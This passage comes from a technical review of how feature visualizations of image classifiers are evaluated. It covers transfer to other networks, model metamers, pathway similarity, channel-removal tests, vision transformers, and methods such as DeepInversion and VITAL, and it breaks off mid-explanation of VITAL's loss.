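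A failure to transfer is just as ambiguous. If only one of the six networks uses the sticker, a faithful visualization of that network should fail on the other five. A researcher who chose a method by its transferability score would then reject the visualization that reveals the problem. In *DiG IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2024) generate images on which classifiers disagree as much as possible and analyse them to find systematic mistakes.

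Whether an image should transfer to other models depends on its purpose. Someone studying how image classifiers in general represent lemons should prefer images that transfer. Someone auditing one classifier should look closely at images that it recognizes with confidence and others don't, since they may show either a quirk that affects its output on real photographs or a pattern that never occurs in them. Transfer scores alone can't distinguish these cases, but the auditor could add the suspected feature to ordinary photographs, for example by pasting in a sticker, and check whether the classifier's output changes.

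### Metamers

Weak optimization and excessive activation could both explain why other models fail to recognize an optimized image. Research on model metamers largely rules out both explanations. A model metamer is an artificial stimulus that produces nearly the same activations as a particular natural one at some stage of a network. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers by starting from noise and adjusting it until its activations matched those of a photograph. They kept a metamer only if the match was far better than between random pairs of photographs and the network gave both images the same label. Every accepted metamer therefore succeeds on own-model accuracy, and its activations at the matched stage are close to those of a natural image.

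Feather and colleagues then tested each vision model's metamers, made from an early, middle or late stage, on all the other vision models and averaged the others' accuracy. The 28 other models tested on a standard ResNet-50's metamers generally failed to recognize those from its late stages. Models trained without labels gave similar results, so the problem isn't specific to training on class names.

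This happens because each layer can map different images to the same activations, and later layers can't recover the difference. Some of this is desirable, since a network should recognize a lemon anywhere in the frame. But a standard network also treats some noise-like images as equivalent to a photograph of a lemon, and other networks don't. Feather and colleagues call such invariances idiosyncratic. A feature visualization can therefore produce natural activations at a late stage even if only the original network can recognize it.

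Changes to training or architecture can make a model's invariances less idiosyncratic. Other models recognized metamers from adversarially trained networks significantly more often than those from networks trained the standard way. Metamers from a version of AlexNet that blurs before downsampling were also easier for other models to recognize, but only when generated from intermediate stages. Across 219 stages of the vision models, how often other models recognized a stage's metamers correlated strongly with how often people did.

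The search procedure also affects how recognizable the images are. Feather and colleagues left out penalties that favour natural-looking images because these can hide the differences the test is meant to detect. When they added a smoothness penalty to metamers of a standard AlexNet, people recognized them more often, though still less often than metamers from an adversarially trained version. MACO's fixed magnitudes also push its images towards natural ones, so part of its advantage over the Fourier method may come from this constraint rather than from showing the network's features more accurately.

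*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) compares two searches on the same networks. One produced metamers. The other, called SnS, uses no gradients and looks for images that keep a unit's response while changing the original photograph's representation as much as possible. Other networks recognized late-layer metamers of standard networks poorly but recognized the SnS images far more often, even though these lay further from the original photographs. The same network can therefore have some images that other networks recognize and some that they don't, and a low transferability score may reflect which kind the search tends to find.

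Another option is to remove quirks during optimization. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) describes optimizing metamers on several networks, switching between them every few iterations. This can produce natural-looking, recognizable metamers even for late layers, where metamers of single networks remain unrecognizable. These images show what the networks have in common, so they are less suitable for explaining any one network. A fair transfer test would also need networks that weren't used in the optimization.

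### Images optimized for neurons in the visual cortex

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they optimize images on a computer model of a living neuron, because the image may exploit a quirk of the model and fail to excite the real neuron. Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues tested this in *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images* with two models of neurons in V4, a mid-level visual area of the macaque brain. Their Gaussian model takes its features from a pre-trained, adversarially robust ResNet-50. Their Attention model uses a small convolutional network trained from scratch on the neural recordings.

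They picked 90 neurons that both models predicted reasonably well, with a correlation of at least 0.5 between predicted and recorded responses. For each neuron they optimized images on one model and measured the predicted response either on separately trained copies of it or on the other model. Plain gradient ascent competed with a method called EGG, which uses a diffusion model, a generator trained on ImageNet photographs, to steer the search towards natural images. The average predicted responses were:

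| Images made on | Measured on | Gradient ascent | EGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Gaussian | 11.43 | 11.76 |
| Attention | Gaussian | 4.42 | 5.50 |
| Attention | Attention | 7.59 | 10.56 |
| Gaussian | Attention | 5.51 | 6.53 |

Comparisons are fairest when the same model measures both sets of images, because the two models may scale strong responses differently. On the Gaussian model, gradient-ascent images from the Attention model produced 39% of the response that the Gaussian model's own images did. On the Attention model, images from the Gaussian model produced 73% of the response that the Attention model's own images did. An image optimized on one architecture therefore loses much of its gain on another, even though both models predict the same neuron.

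EGG increased responses across architectures by 19% and 24%, and both gains were statistically significant. The natural-image prior seems to have suppressed some patterns that worked on only one model. But EGG also increased responses within the Attention architecture by 39%, so the corresponding cross-architecture response fell from 73% to 62% of the within-Attention response, even though it rose in absolute terms.

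Pierzchlewicz and colleagues note that adding priors can obscure a model's biases. This matters less in their setting because they are studying the real neuron, and a model's quirks are errors.

### Finding a counterpart for an internal unit

Both the class tests and the neuron test require us to know what to measure in the second model. Every ImageNet classifier has a "lemon" logit, and both V4 models predict the same recorded neuron. Internal channels have no comparable match, because channel 212 in one network has no particular relation to channel 212 in another.

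The researcher has to match the units first. The simplest way is to run many photographs through both networks and choose the unit in network B whose activations correlate best with those of the unit in network A:

$$m = \arg\max_j \operatorname{corr}_{x \in \mathcal{D}}\big(a(x),\, b_j(x)\big)$$

The test then measures how strongly the optimized image activates unit $m$, for example as a percentile of the unit's activations on photographs. Suppose an image made for a curve detector in A reaches only the 60th percentile of the matched unit in B. If the units have a correlation of 0.9 on photographs, the image probably relies on something that A's unit responds to and B's doesn't. If the correlation is only 0.3, the low percentile is weak evidence of this, because the units may detect different things. The photographs that activate A's unit most provide a baseline. If they typically reach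 the 97th percentile in B, the gap between 97 and 60 is due to the optimized image and not to a poor match.

One unit in A may also correspond to a combination of several units in B. The V4 experiment suggests a way round this. A researcher could treat A's unit as if it were the recorded neuron and fit a weighted sum of B's activations to predict it:

$$\hat{a}(x) = w^\top b(x) + w_0$$

The fit should use one set of photographs and the check should use another, with a minimum correlation such as the 0.5 that Pierzchlewicz and colleagues required. This threshold excludes units that B can't reproduce, which may be the ones peculiar to A, so the share of excluded units should be reported with the score. The prediction is also less reliable if the optimized image pushes B's activations far outside the range used for the fit.

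A sparse autoencoder could match many features at once. It represents a network's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list, and training one on two networks together gives them a common list. A researcher could then optimize an image for a feature through network A and measure the same feature's activation in network B. Before trusting the result, the researcher would need to check that the feature is active on the same photographs in both networks, because some of an autoencoder's features can be active for only one of them.

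## Whether the network processes the image as it does natural ones

Two images can get the same label, or activate a unit equally strongly, for different reasons. A network might recognize a photograph of a lemon by its outline and skin, but an optimized image by a faint pattern that never occurs in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues therefore proposed comparing the activations that natural images and visualizations produce in every layer leading up to the unit. The idea came from their rewired network, in which photographs activate the final unit through one intermediate unit and visualizations activate it through another. They wanted to know whether something similar happens in an unmodified network.

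### From activations to pathway similarity

Photographs of the same class share features, such as cats' paws or aeroplanes' wings, so they should activate some of the same units. If a visualization of the "cat" logit shows how the network recognizes cats, it should activate many of the units that cat photographs activate.

Let $h_\ell(x)$ be the list of all activations in layer $\ell$ for image $x$. To compare two images, Geirhos and colleagues replace each activation with its rank within the layer and correlate the ranks:

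$$s_\ell(x_i, x_j) = \operatorname{corr}\big(\operatorname{rank} h_\ell(x_i),\ \operatorname{rank} h_\ell(x_j)\big)$$

This is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if the units have the same order of activation for both images, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The activations (1, 5, 2) and (3, 40, 7) have a correlation of 1, because in both lists the second unit is the most active and the first is the least. Unlike an unscaled feature distance, the correlation therefore doesn't penalize an optimized image merely for activating the same units more strongly.

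They average this correlation over three kinds of pair:

- $s_{\text{same}}$, for two photographs of the same class
- $s_{\text{diff}}$, for two photographs of different classes
- $s_{\text{vis}}$, for a visualization and a photograph of the class it was made for

Pathway similarity places the visualization on a scale between the two photograph baselines:

$$P_\ell = \frac{s_{\text{vis}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}$$

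A score of 1 means that a lemon visualization resembles lemon photographs as much as they resemble each other, and a score of 0 means that it resembles them no more than a bus photograph does. If $s_{\text{vis}}$ is 0.22, $s_{\text{diff}}$ is 0.20 and $s_{\text{same}}$ is 0.40, then $P_\ell$ is 0.02 / 0.20 = 0.1. The score is low because nearly all of the raw correlation of 0.22 is similarity that photographs of different classes also have.

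### The test on Inception-V1

Geirhos and colleagues ran the check on the class units of Inception-V1, because they knew which photographs each unit should respond to. They picked ten classes at random and made ten visualizations for each with the Fourier method of Olah and colleagues. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.

Comparing every pair of images was impractical. Inception-V1 has 138 layers and sub-layers, and computing one rank correlation for the largest, which has 802,816 values, takes about a third of a second. At that speed, comparing all pairs of validation photographs from different classes would take about 1,800 years. Even with ten classes, the researchers compared only every tenth same-class pair, every hundredth different-class pair and every fifth pair of a visualization and a photograph. If the network had classified all 50 validation photographs of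 each class correctly, this would leave about 1,000 to 1,200 pairs of each kind per layer. Because each image appears in many pairs, the pairs amount to far fewer independent observations.

Pathway similarity stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Pearson correlation and cosine similarity, which use the activations instead of their ranks, showed the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualization may differ from photographs in low-level features such as edges. But the low scores extend into layers that Olah and colleagues describe as responding to parts of objects, where Geirhos and colleagues would expect a good visualization to match.

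The rise near the end is weaker evidence of natural processing than it may seem, because the search maximizes a class logit and so has to produce activations in the last layers that favour the class, whatever happens earlier. The metamers of Feather and colleagues show that even a noise-like image can match a photograph's late activations almost exactly. Geirhos and colleagues also say that higher correlations in the later layers don't establish that the activations arose along the same paths.

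Scores for the earliest layers are hard to interpret too. Two lemon photographs may share hardly more edges and colours than a photograph of a lemon and one of a bus, which makes the denominator small. Geirhos and colleagues dropped layers where the two baselines differed by less than 0.01. In a layer just above that limit, an error of 0.005 in $s_{\text{vis}}$ changes the score by 0.5. They also smoothed the published curve over seven neighbouring layers, which reduces this noise but blurs the point where the rise begins. The middle layers provide the strongest evidence because the network has started to separate the classes there, yet the visualizations still score close to 0.

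The correlation, like a distance between whole layers, depends on where things are in the frame. This affects pairs of photographs too, and the baselines partly correct for it. But photographs tend to have their subject near the centre, while many visualizations repeat a motif across the frame. Averaging each channel over all positions before computing the correlation would show how much of the low similarity comes from layout.

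Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations don't explain how networks process natural images. They tested ten classes in one network with one visualization method, and didn't test intermediate channels. They acknowledge that other networks might give different results.

### Whether any unusual image would fail

An anonymous reviewer asked whether the visualizations scored low simply because they are out-of-distribution. The network might process every unfamiliar image differently, in which case the low scores would not be specific to feature visualization.

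Geirhos and colleagues responded by recomputing the two baselines with photographs from other collections. ImageNet-V2 has new photographs of the original classes, on which standard networks are about 10 to 15% less accurate. NINCO, a collection for testing how networks handle unfamiliar input, contains no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these collections resembled each other inside the network far more than visualizations resembled ImageNet photographs. If an ordinary change of distribution were enough to disrupt processing, the photographs should not have resembled each other much.

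This rules out the simplest version of the objection, but the new baselines compare unfamiliar photographs with each other, whereas $s_{\text{vis}}$ compares an unfamiliar image with a familiar photograph. Two NINCO photographs of the same species could activate similar units even if the network processed both differently from anything in ImageNet. A closer control would compare ImageNet-V2 photographs of lemons with ImageNet ones. NINCO photographs can't be used this way because ImageNet has no photographs of the same classes.

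All the control images are also photographs. Geirhos and colleagues concede that visualizations may be much further from ImageNet than NINCO is. Drawings of lemons would test this, since people recognize them easily even though they lack the texture and lighting of a photograph. If drawings also scored near 0 in the middle layers, the check would mostly detect that an image isn't a photograph. If they scored 0.6, the failure would be more specific to optimized images.

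For someone who wants to use visualizations as explanations, it may not matter much why the network processes them differently from natural images. The cause matters more for finding a remedy, because making the visualizations more natural would help only if their unfamiliarity were the problem.

### Similar activations and shared pathways

Geirhos and colleagues define a path as a set of connected units that starts at the input and ends at the unit under study. In the simplest case, they represent each path as a list with a 1 for every unit on the path and a 0 for every other unit, and the correlation between two lists measures how much the paths overlap. They then replace the ones and zeros with activations.

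That last step changes what the score measures. A unit can be highly active without influencing the target, and the correlation still counts it. Suppose a layer has three units, which respond to pitted skin, yellow and wood grain respectively, and the lemon logit is twice the first activation plus the second, so wood grain has no effect on it. The table compares two images with a photograph of a lemon on a wooden table. The photograph's activations are (3, 2, 5). The comparison uses cosine similarity because it is easier to follow than rank correlation when there are only three units. A unit's contribution is its activation times its weight in the logit.

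| Image | Activations | Similarity of activations | Similarity of contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized image of lemon rind | (6, 4, 0) | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Photograph of the table with a yellow cloth | (0, 1, 5) | 0.86 | 0.32 |

The table without a lemon has activations closer to the photograph's than the rind does. However, the rind matches the photograph perfectly when we compare contributions, because pits and yellow contribute to the logit in the same proportions in both images.

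Real photographs of a class often share a setting, which raises $s_{\text{same}}$. A visualization that shows only what causes the unit to respond should leave the setting out, as Olah and colleagues hope, and it would then score below 1 because it worked as intended. This could explain part of the published result, but it would explain a score near 0 only if almost everything that lemon photographs share within the network, beyond what all photographs share, had no effect on the lemon logit. That is plausible for some early layers but less so for layers that respond to parts of objects.

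In a real network, the contribution of unit $i$ is often approximated by its activation times the gradient of the target activation $a$:

$$c_i(x) = h_i(x)\,\frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial h_i(x)}$$

The check could use these values instead of the raw activations. Görgün and colleagues already weight activations by relevance when making VITAL images of intermediate neurons. But the gradient describes only small changes around the current activations, so it can be misleading if an optimized image pushes a unit far outside its normal range. Different rules for assigning relevance would also give different scores.

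A causal test avoids these rules. The experimenter finds the units that the network needs to recognize lemon photographs, sets them to zero, and runs the optimized image through the altered network. If the lemon logit stays high, the image must be raising it through other units.

### A misleading image that passes

Geirhos and colleagues describe their check as necessary but not sufficient, because a misleading image can pass it. In their example, every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and a unit responds to the grass but not to the cow. A visualization of this unit that shows a realistic cow on grass would pass because it would activate the same units as the photographs do, but the viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

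This image might even score higher on the check than a better one. A picture of bare grass would show exactly what the unit responds to, but it wouldn't activate the cow-related units that all the photographs activate, so its pathway similarity would probably be lower. Weighting by contribution would fix this, since cow-related units contribute nothing to the unit's activation. It still wouldn't reveal that the cow image is misleading, because that image also contains grass and its contributions would match those of the photographs. To find the problem, someone would have to edit out the cow and see that the unit's activation hardly changes.

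Strongly activating photographs have the same weakness. Geirhos and colleagues point out that they would pass by definition, because they are natural images. The ambiguous photograph of a bird on a branch therefore passes. Passing means that an image is typical input, but it doesn't show how well the image explains the unit.

### Photographs altered to activate a class more strongly

Geirhos and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new visualization method run the check on it. *Feature Accentuation* (Hamblin and colleagues, 2024) does this for a method that starts from a photograph instead of noise. The method raises the chosen activation while penalizing changes to the photograph's activations in an earlier layer, and a setting, $\lambda$, controls the penalty's strength.

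They altered 1,751 correctly classified validation photographs from 50 random classes, each towards its own class, and repeated this for five values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 10. They used Pearson correlation to compare each altered image with the other photographs of its class. They left out the photograph it came from because that correlation would be trivially high.

With a moderate penalty, the altered images correlated more strongly with photographs of the class than those photographs did with each other. Hamblin and colleagues call such images "super-natural". With a strong penalty, scores were excellent in the early layers but worse in later ones. With no penalty, the images drifted towards conventional visualizations, which did poorly on the same measure, so starting from a photograph is not enough to keep the processing natural.

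An image can score higher than real photographs do, even though Geirhos and colleagues treat $s_{\text{same}}$ as an upper bound. $s_{\text{same}}$ is only the average similarity between two individual photographs, each with its own peculiarities. Suppose each photograph's activations are a pattern common to the class plus independent variation, and two photographs correlate at 0.40. The common pattern alone would then correlate with each photograph at $\sqrt{0.40}$, or about 0.63. With $s_{\text{diff}}$ at 0.20, the common pattern's pathway similarity would be about 2.2. Exaggerating the features of a class and weakening everything else could easily move an image toward this pattern. As with the distances in feature space, the sensible target is the photographs' own score.

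The success is also less surprising than a similar score would be for an image made from noise. The altered image starts as an ordinary photograph of the right class, so its initial score is at the natural level. The penalty then keeps its activations in one layer close to those of a photograph, which is close to optimizing the score itself. Hamblin and colleagues found that the choice of layer for the penalty made only a small difference, though the earliest and latest layers they tried did slightly worse.

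Their experiment doesn't cover every use of the method. They also alter photographs towards classes the photographs don't show, for example to explain why the network mistook a barber shop for a truck. In the pathway test, they altered every image towards its correct class, so the result doesn't establish that the truck-like barber shop activates the units that trucks do. The cow problem also remains, since a photograph of a cow altered to increase a grass unit's response will probably still show the cow.

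### Removing the channels that a prediction depends on

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) applies a causal test to attribution methods, a related kind of explanation that produces a heat map of the pixels that mattered for a prediction. A common way to score the map, called insertion, is to start from a blank image, add the photograph's pixels in order of importance, and average the probability of the predicted class along the way. Zhang and McMillan suspected that a map could score well through "pathway rerouting", in which the network reaches the right answer through units that played no part in classifying the complete photograph.

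To provoke it, they wrote an optimizer called EQO that searches directly for masks with the highest insertion score. Then they tested whether the score depended on the original channels. For each photograph, they set channels near the end of the network to zero one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss reduced the predicted class's probability most, until the probability had fallen to half its original value. They kept these channels at zero while repeating the insertion test, and computed

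$$\rho = \frac{\text{insertion score with the channels removed}}{\text{insertion score with the network intact}}$$

A $\rho$ of 0.4 means 40% of the score remains. A value close to 1 means the score for the masked images hardly depends on the channels that mattered for the complete photograph.

They also used cosine similarity and mean squared error (MSE) to measure how closely activations in the last block of features for the masked images matched those for the complete photograph. The table shows their ImageNet results for EQO, two established attribution methods, and Value Matching. Value Matching is a version of EQO that blocks any step that would move an activation further from its value on the complete photograph.

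| Method | VGG16: ρ | VGG16: cosine | VGG16: MSE | ResNet-50: ρ | ResNet-50: cosine | ResNet-50: MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQO | 0.793 | 0.344 | 3.619 | 0.822 | 0.592 | 1.494 |
| Value Matching | 0.360 | 0.688 | 0.545 | 0.422 | 0.758 | 0.412 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.358 | 0.640 | 0.573 | 0.421 | 0.708 | 0.495 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.357 | 0.260 | 1.173 | 0.335 | 0.485 | 0.817 |

EQO scored higher on $\rho$ than every other method in the comparison, none of which exceeded 0.424 on VGG16 or 0.458 on ResNet-50. Removing the same number of channels at random from VGG16 left the scores almost unchanged (average $\rho$ of about 0.995), so the drop for the other methods comes from the particular channels removed. The gap between EQO and the other methods also held across three layers of VGG16 and three stopping thresholds.

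Cosine similarity gives a different ranking. Zhang and McMillan write that EQO's activations have a lower cosine similarity to those of the complete photograph than the other methods' do, but Integrated Gradients has an even lower similarity on both networks. The $\rho$ of Integrated Gradients is nevertheless among the lowest, so its small score does depend on the original channels. This is a published case of low activation similarity without a separate route. It should be treated with some caution because the insertion score of Integrated Gradients on VGG16 is only 0.098, compared with 0.729 for EQO, and $\rho$ is a share of that small number.

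A high $\rho$ may also arise without any new route. Zhang and McMillan stop removing channels once the probability has halved, so other channels that support the same class can remain. If EQO's masks activate those channels much more strongly than the photograph did, the class could stay probable. EQO's large MSE is consistent with this stronger activation.

Another of their tests is closer to feature visualization. They gave the optimizer an entirely black image and had it target each of the other 999 classes in turn. The optimizer could vary how much of the image it replaced with a plain grey reference, so it could draw patterns in black and grey. GoogLeNet, the network that Geirhos and colleagues studied, assigned the result to the target class in 97.9% of cases, and ResNet-50 did so in 97.1%. With Value Matching, the rate was at most 0.1% on all six networks tested. But a variant of the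 filter that blocks fewer steps reached 95.2% on VGG16, although its $\rho$ of 0.424 was unremarkable. A method can therefore pass the channel test and still produce target classes from an entirely black image.

The three studies answer related questions with quite different comparisons:

| Study | Image under test | Natural reference | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues | Class visualization made from noise | Other photographs of the class | Rank correlation in each layer, scaled between two baselines |
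| Hamblin and colleagues | Photograph altered towards its class | Other photographs of the class | Pearson correlation in each layer, relative to photographs |
| Zhang and McMillan | Partly masked photograph | The same photograph, complete | Activation match and removal of important channels |

Only Zhang and McMillan intervene in the network, but they didn't test feature visualizations. Their method needs a complete photograph for each test image, and a visualization optimized from noise has none. A researcher could instead choose the channels for a whole class. For example, they could find the channels whose removal most lowers the "lemon" probability on one set of lemon photographs, then remove those channels while testing both the visualization and a second set of photographs. If the average probability falls from 0.90 to 0.36 for the second set, but only from 0.99 to 0.89 for the visualization,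 then $\rho$ is 0.4 for the photographs and 0.9 for the visualization.

That gap would suggest a separate route, but the visualization might also survive because it activates the remaining lemon channels more strongly than any photograph does. To rule this out, the researcher could stop the search when the lemon logit reaches a value typical of photographs, then remove the channels.

### Adapting the check to vision transformers

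Researchers call the list of numbers at each position of a vision transformer a token, and the one at the extra position used for classification the classification token. The obvious adaptation of the check correlates all 197 tokens of a ViT-B/16 layer at once, which again mixes what the image shows with where it shows it. Averaging the patch tokens first would remove the effect of position:

$$\bar h_\ell(x) = \frac{1}{196}\sum_{t=1}^{196} h_{\ell,t}(x)$$

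One could then compute $P_\ell$ separately from $\bar h_\ell$ and from the classification token. The distinction matters most at the end of the network. If the model computes its logits from the classification token alone, the other 196 tokens in the last block's output can't affect the class, but they would get more than 99% of the weight in a correlation over all the tokens.

Activations that are large for every image also inflate cosine similarity. The activations (50, 1, −1) and (50, −1, 1) have a similarity of 0.998, although they share only the 50. Subtracting the average activations over natural images removes the 50 and gives a similarity of −1. The scaling between baselines doesn't fully solve this, because a large shared component pushes $s_{\text{same}}$ and $s_{\text{diff}}$ close together and makes the score unstable.

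Zhang and McMillan's results for DeiT-Small, a small vision transformer, may show this effect. The cosine similarity in its last attention module was 0.826 for EQO, 0.918 for Value Matching, and between 0.858 and 0.871 for the other five methods. The order is as expected, but even EQO, whose masks on a black canvas produced the requested class in 99.5% of cases, scored above 0.8. Value Matching has an advantage because it directly constrains the activations being measured.

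Their removal test worked less well on DeiT-Small, where they masked patch tokens instead of channels. There, $\rho$ was 0.453 for EQO and 0.397 for Value Matching. The difference was statistically clear over 500 images, but two established methods, AttnLRP and SLOC, scored 0.467 and 0.462, slightly worse than EQO. The test probably worked less well because a token describes all the features of one image region, so masking it mainly tests which regions matter. Removing individual coordinates, or neurons inside a block, would be closer to the test on convolutional networks.

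The typical result may also differ for transformers, because they build up their representations less gradually. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) describes a finding by Raghu and colleagues that a vision transformer's layers resemble each other much more than a ResNet's do. If so, transformers may show no sharp rise in the last third of the layers, and a visualization that differs from photographs in the early layers may differ throughout.

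Raghu and colleagues compared layers with Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA), which is popular for comparing networks but unsuitable for testing whether visualizations and photographs share pathways. CKA measures whether two sets of activations have the same pattern of similarities among images, regardless of which units carry it. If each class's visualization were paired with a photograph of that class, CKA could be 1 even if the network represented the visualizations with entirely different units from the photographs, as long as every pair of visualizations, such as lemon and orange, was as similar as the corresponding pair of photographs.

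It isn't clear that anyone has checked whether vision transformers process images optimized for them as they do natural ones, although researchers continue to make such images. *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (2025) presents images that maximize neurons in several large vision models, along with images for a ViT-B/16 with random weights. The random network is a control to confirm that the patterns come from training, but it doesn't show whether photographs activate the trained networks in the same way.

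In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) produce striking candidates for the check. They start with a white canvas, change one randomly chosen colour value at a time, and keep the change if it moves the image's representation closer to a chosen target. After 50,000 attempts, the canvas still looks almost blank. On OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, they changed about 0.29% of the values on average, and the intended ImageNet class ranked first among 1,000 in 94.1% of cases. On DINOv3, which learned from images without labels, they changed 0.61%, and the intended class ranked first in 85.8% of cases. Both models were B/16 vision transformers.

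Gupta and colleagues conclude that these speckled images and photographs reach the target by "distinct pixel-space routes". They gradually blended each speckled image into a photograph of the target, and the similarity to the target often fell sharply partway and recovered near the photograph. This result describes the blends between two images and doesn't show which activations the two images share inside the network. The experiment also needs a baseline that blends two ordinary photographs. Two lemon photographs, for example, might also produce a dip, because the mixture shows two faint lemons on top of each other.

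Recording the activations would be a more direct test. The final representations of the speckled canvas and the photograph are both close to the target, so their activations must become more alike somewhere in the network. Computing pathway similarity block by block would show whether this happens early or only in the last few blocks.

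## Methods that optimize what the metrics measure

Any of these measurements can be optimized directly. Someone could search for the image with the lowest plausibility score for "lemon" and would probably find one that scores better than most real lemon photographs. The score would still be accurate, since the image would lie close to lemon photographs in the chosen layer. But it would be poor evidence that the image resembles lemons in any other way, because the search would have reached a low score whether or not the image did.

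The loss that published methods minimize usually overlaps only partly with a metric, so it matters how much of a good score follows from the loss alone. Choosing settings can also create an overlap, because someone who tries twenty settings and keeps the one with the lowest FID has optimized FID too. Yin and colleagues, for example, trained new classifiers on DeepInversion images of the CIFAR-10 classes and reported the classifiers' accuracy, but they had already chosen DeepInversion's settings with a grid search for that same accuracy.

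### Learned image priors

Nguyen and colleagues describe a method from 2016 that restricts the search to images a generator can produce. The generator $G$ turns a code $h$, a list of 4,096 numbers, into an image. Its developers trained it to reverse part of the CaffeNet classifier, so that the features of a photograph give back roughly the same photograph. A further loss pushed its outputs towards realism. The search then adjusts the code instead of the pixels:

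$$h^* = \arg\max_h \,[\,a(G(h)) - R(h)\,]$$

Each step changes the whole image in a coordinated way, which prevents most pixel noise. The same survey gives a probabilistic account of such methods. If $p(x)$ is the probability of image $x$ among natural images and $p(y \mid x)$ is the classifier's probability for class $y$, the search raises

$$\log p(x, y) = \log p(x) + \log p(y \mid x)$$

The first term increases as the image becomes more natural. FID and the plausibility score are rough proxies for the same quantity, so a good result on either mostly confirms that the prior was effective. Fel and colleagues excluded learned priors from their benchmark for this reason. MACO has a milder version of the problem, since its fixed magnitudes make any comparison of average spectra circular.

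Recognition by other networks isn't a very independent measure either. A generator that can draw only ordinary objects will usually draw something that other classifiers recognize, even if the unit under study responds to something else.

Activation is more informative when the comparison includes unoptimized images from the same generator. Augustin and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to generate eight images of each of many objects, and started the search for each neuron from the object whose images activated it most on average. They report that images from the default prompt did not activate the neurons strongly, while the optimized images did. The generator can explain why both sets look realistic, but the difference in activation comes from the optimization.

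### DeepInversion

Many convolutional networks contain batch-normalization layers, which rescale each channel during training and store a running mean and variance of its activations. Yin and colleagues use these stored values as a summary of the training photographs, which they no longer need. They optimize a batch of images $\hat{x}$ with intended classes $y$ to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}(\hat{x}, y) + \alpha_{\text{tv}} R_{\text{TV}}(\hat{x}) + \alpha_{\ell_2} \|\hat{x}\|_2 + \alpha_f R_{\text{feature}}(\hat{x})$$

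$$R_{\text{feature}}(\hat{x}) = \sum_\ell \|\mu_\ell(\hat{x}) - \mu_\ell^{\text{BN}}\|_2 + \sum_\ell \|\sigma^2_\ell(\hat{x}) - \sigma_\ell^{2,\text{BN}}\|_2$$

The first term penalizes a low probability for the intended class. The second penalizes abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and the third penalizes extreme pixel values. In the last term, $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma^2_\ell$ are the means and variances of layer $\ell$'s channels over the batch, and the superscript BN marks the stored values.

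Own-model accuracy is therefore circular, because the first term optimizes it. FID with the network's own features is nearly so, since FID compares means and covariances and the last term matches means and variances. Görgün and colleagues ran DeepInversion on DenseNet121 together with VITAL and Plug-In Inversion, and the rankings came apart:

| Method | Own-model accuracy (%) | FID, DenseNet121 features | FID, ResNet-50 features | Recognized by CLIP (%) |
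|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInversion | 100.00 | 0.20 | 93.26 | 10.00 |
| VITAL | 99.93 | 0.27 | 79.40 | 58.70 |
| Plug-In Inversion | 100.00 | 1.23 | 377.92 | 11.00 |

DeepInversion has the best FID with DenseNet121 features, but VITAL does better with ResNet-50 features and beats it by almost 49 points with CLIP. DeepInversion has a far better FID than Plug-In Inversion with either extractor, though CLIP recognizes slightly fewer of its images. Matching the stored statistics clearly lowered FID, but it didn't make DenseNet121's images easier for CLIP to recognize.

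The stored values describe all of ImageNet, not one class, so a batch has to contain varied images to match them. With a single image, the last term pushes a picture of a lemon, for example, towards ImageNet's average amounts of fur, brickwork and other features. When Görgün and colleagues reduced the batch from 64 images to one on ResNet-50, FID rose from 35.76 to 123.77 and CLIP recognition fell from 29.90% to 4.73%, while own-model accuracy stayed at 100%.

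Yin and colleagues tested their images on four ImageNet classifiers that played no part in making them. These classifiers recognized between 80.1% and 94.4% of the images made from ResNet-50. The range for DeepDream, which lacks the feature term, was 6.7% to 28.0%. They conclude that the images don't overfit to the network they came from. That seems right for the networks they tested, but all four learned the same classes from the same photographs. CLIP, which was not trained on those classes and photographs, recognized only 29.90% of the ResNet-50 images that Görgün and colleagues made, compared with 69.11% of photographs. Some of this gap could come from differences between the two sets of images.

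Yin and colleagues also trained a copy of ResNet-50 from scratch on 140,000 DeepInversion images, using the original network's outputs as labels. The copy reached 73.8% accuracy on real photographs, against 77.26% for the original. The loss used to generate the images does not include a second network's performance on photographs, so this result is relatively independent evidence that the images, taken together, contain much of what the original network uses.

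The results also show that realism and usefulness can be only loosely related. After a shorter training run, the copy reached 68.0% accuracy with DeepInversion images and 64.0% with 215,000 images from the generator BigGAN, even though BigGAN had a much higher Inception Score (at least 178, compared with 60.6 for DeepInversion). That score is high when a classifier labels images confidently and the labels vary. But BigGAN's images worked better when Yin and colleagues removed half the filters from ResNet-50 and retrained it, giving 63.0% accuracy compared with 55.9% for DeepInversion's.

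### VITAL's sorted activations

Where DeepInversion matches two numbers per channel, VITAL matches the whole distribution of the channel's activations. For a class unit, Görgün and colleagues pick 50 random training photographs of the class, and for an intermediate neuron they use the 50 patches that activate it most. At each optimization step, for each channel in the selected layers, the method does the following:

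1. It sorts each reference image's activations from lowest to highest and averages them rank by rank.
2. It ranks the optimized image's activations.
3. It gives each position in the optimized image the averaged reference value of the same rank as its target.
4. It computes the mean squared difference between activations and targets.

Suppose a channel has only four positions and there are two reference images, with activations (0, 6, 4, 2) and (10, 2, 0, 4). Sorted, they are (0, 2, 4, 6) and (0, 2, 4, 10), and their average is (0, 2, 4, 8). If the optimized image has activations (5, 1, 8, 2), its lowest value is in the second position, so that position gets the target 0. The full list of targets is (4, 0, 8, 2), and the loss is

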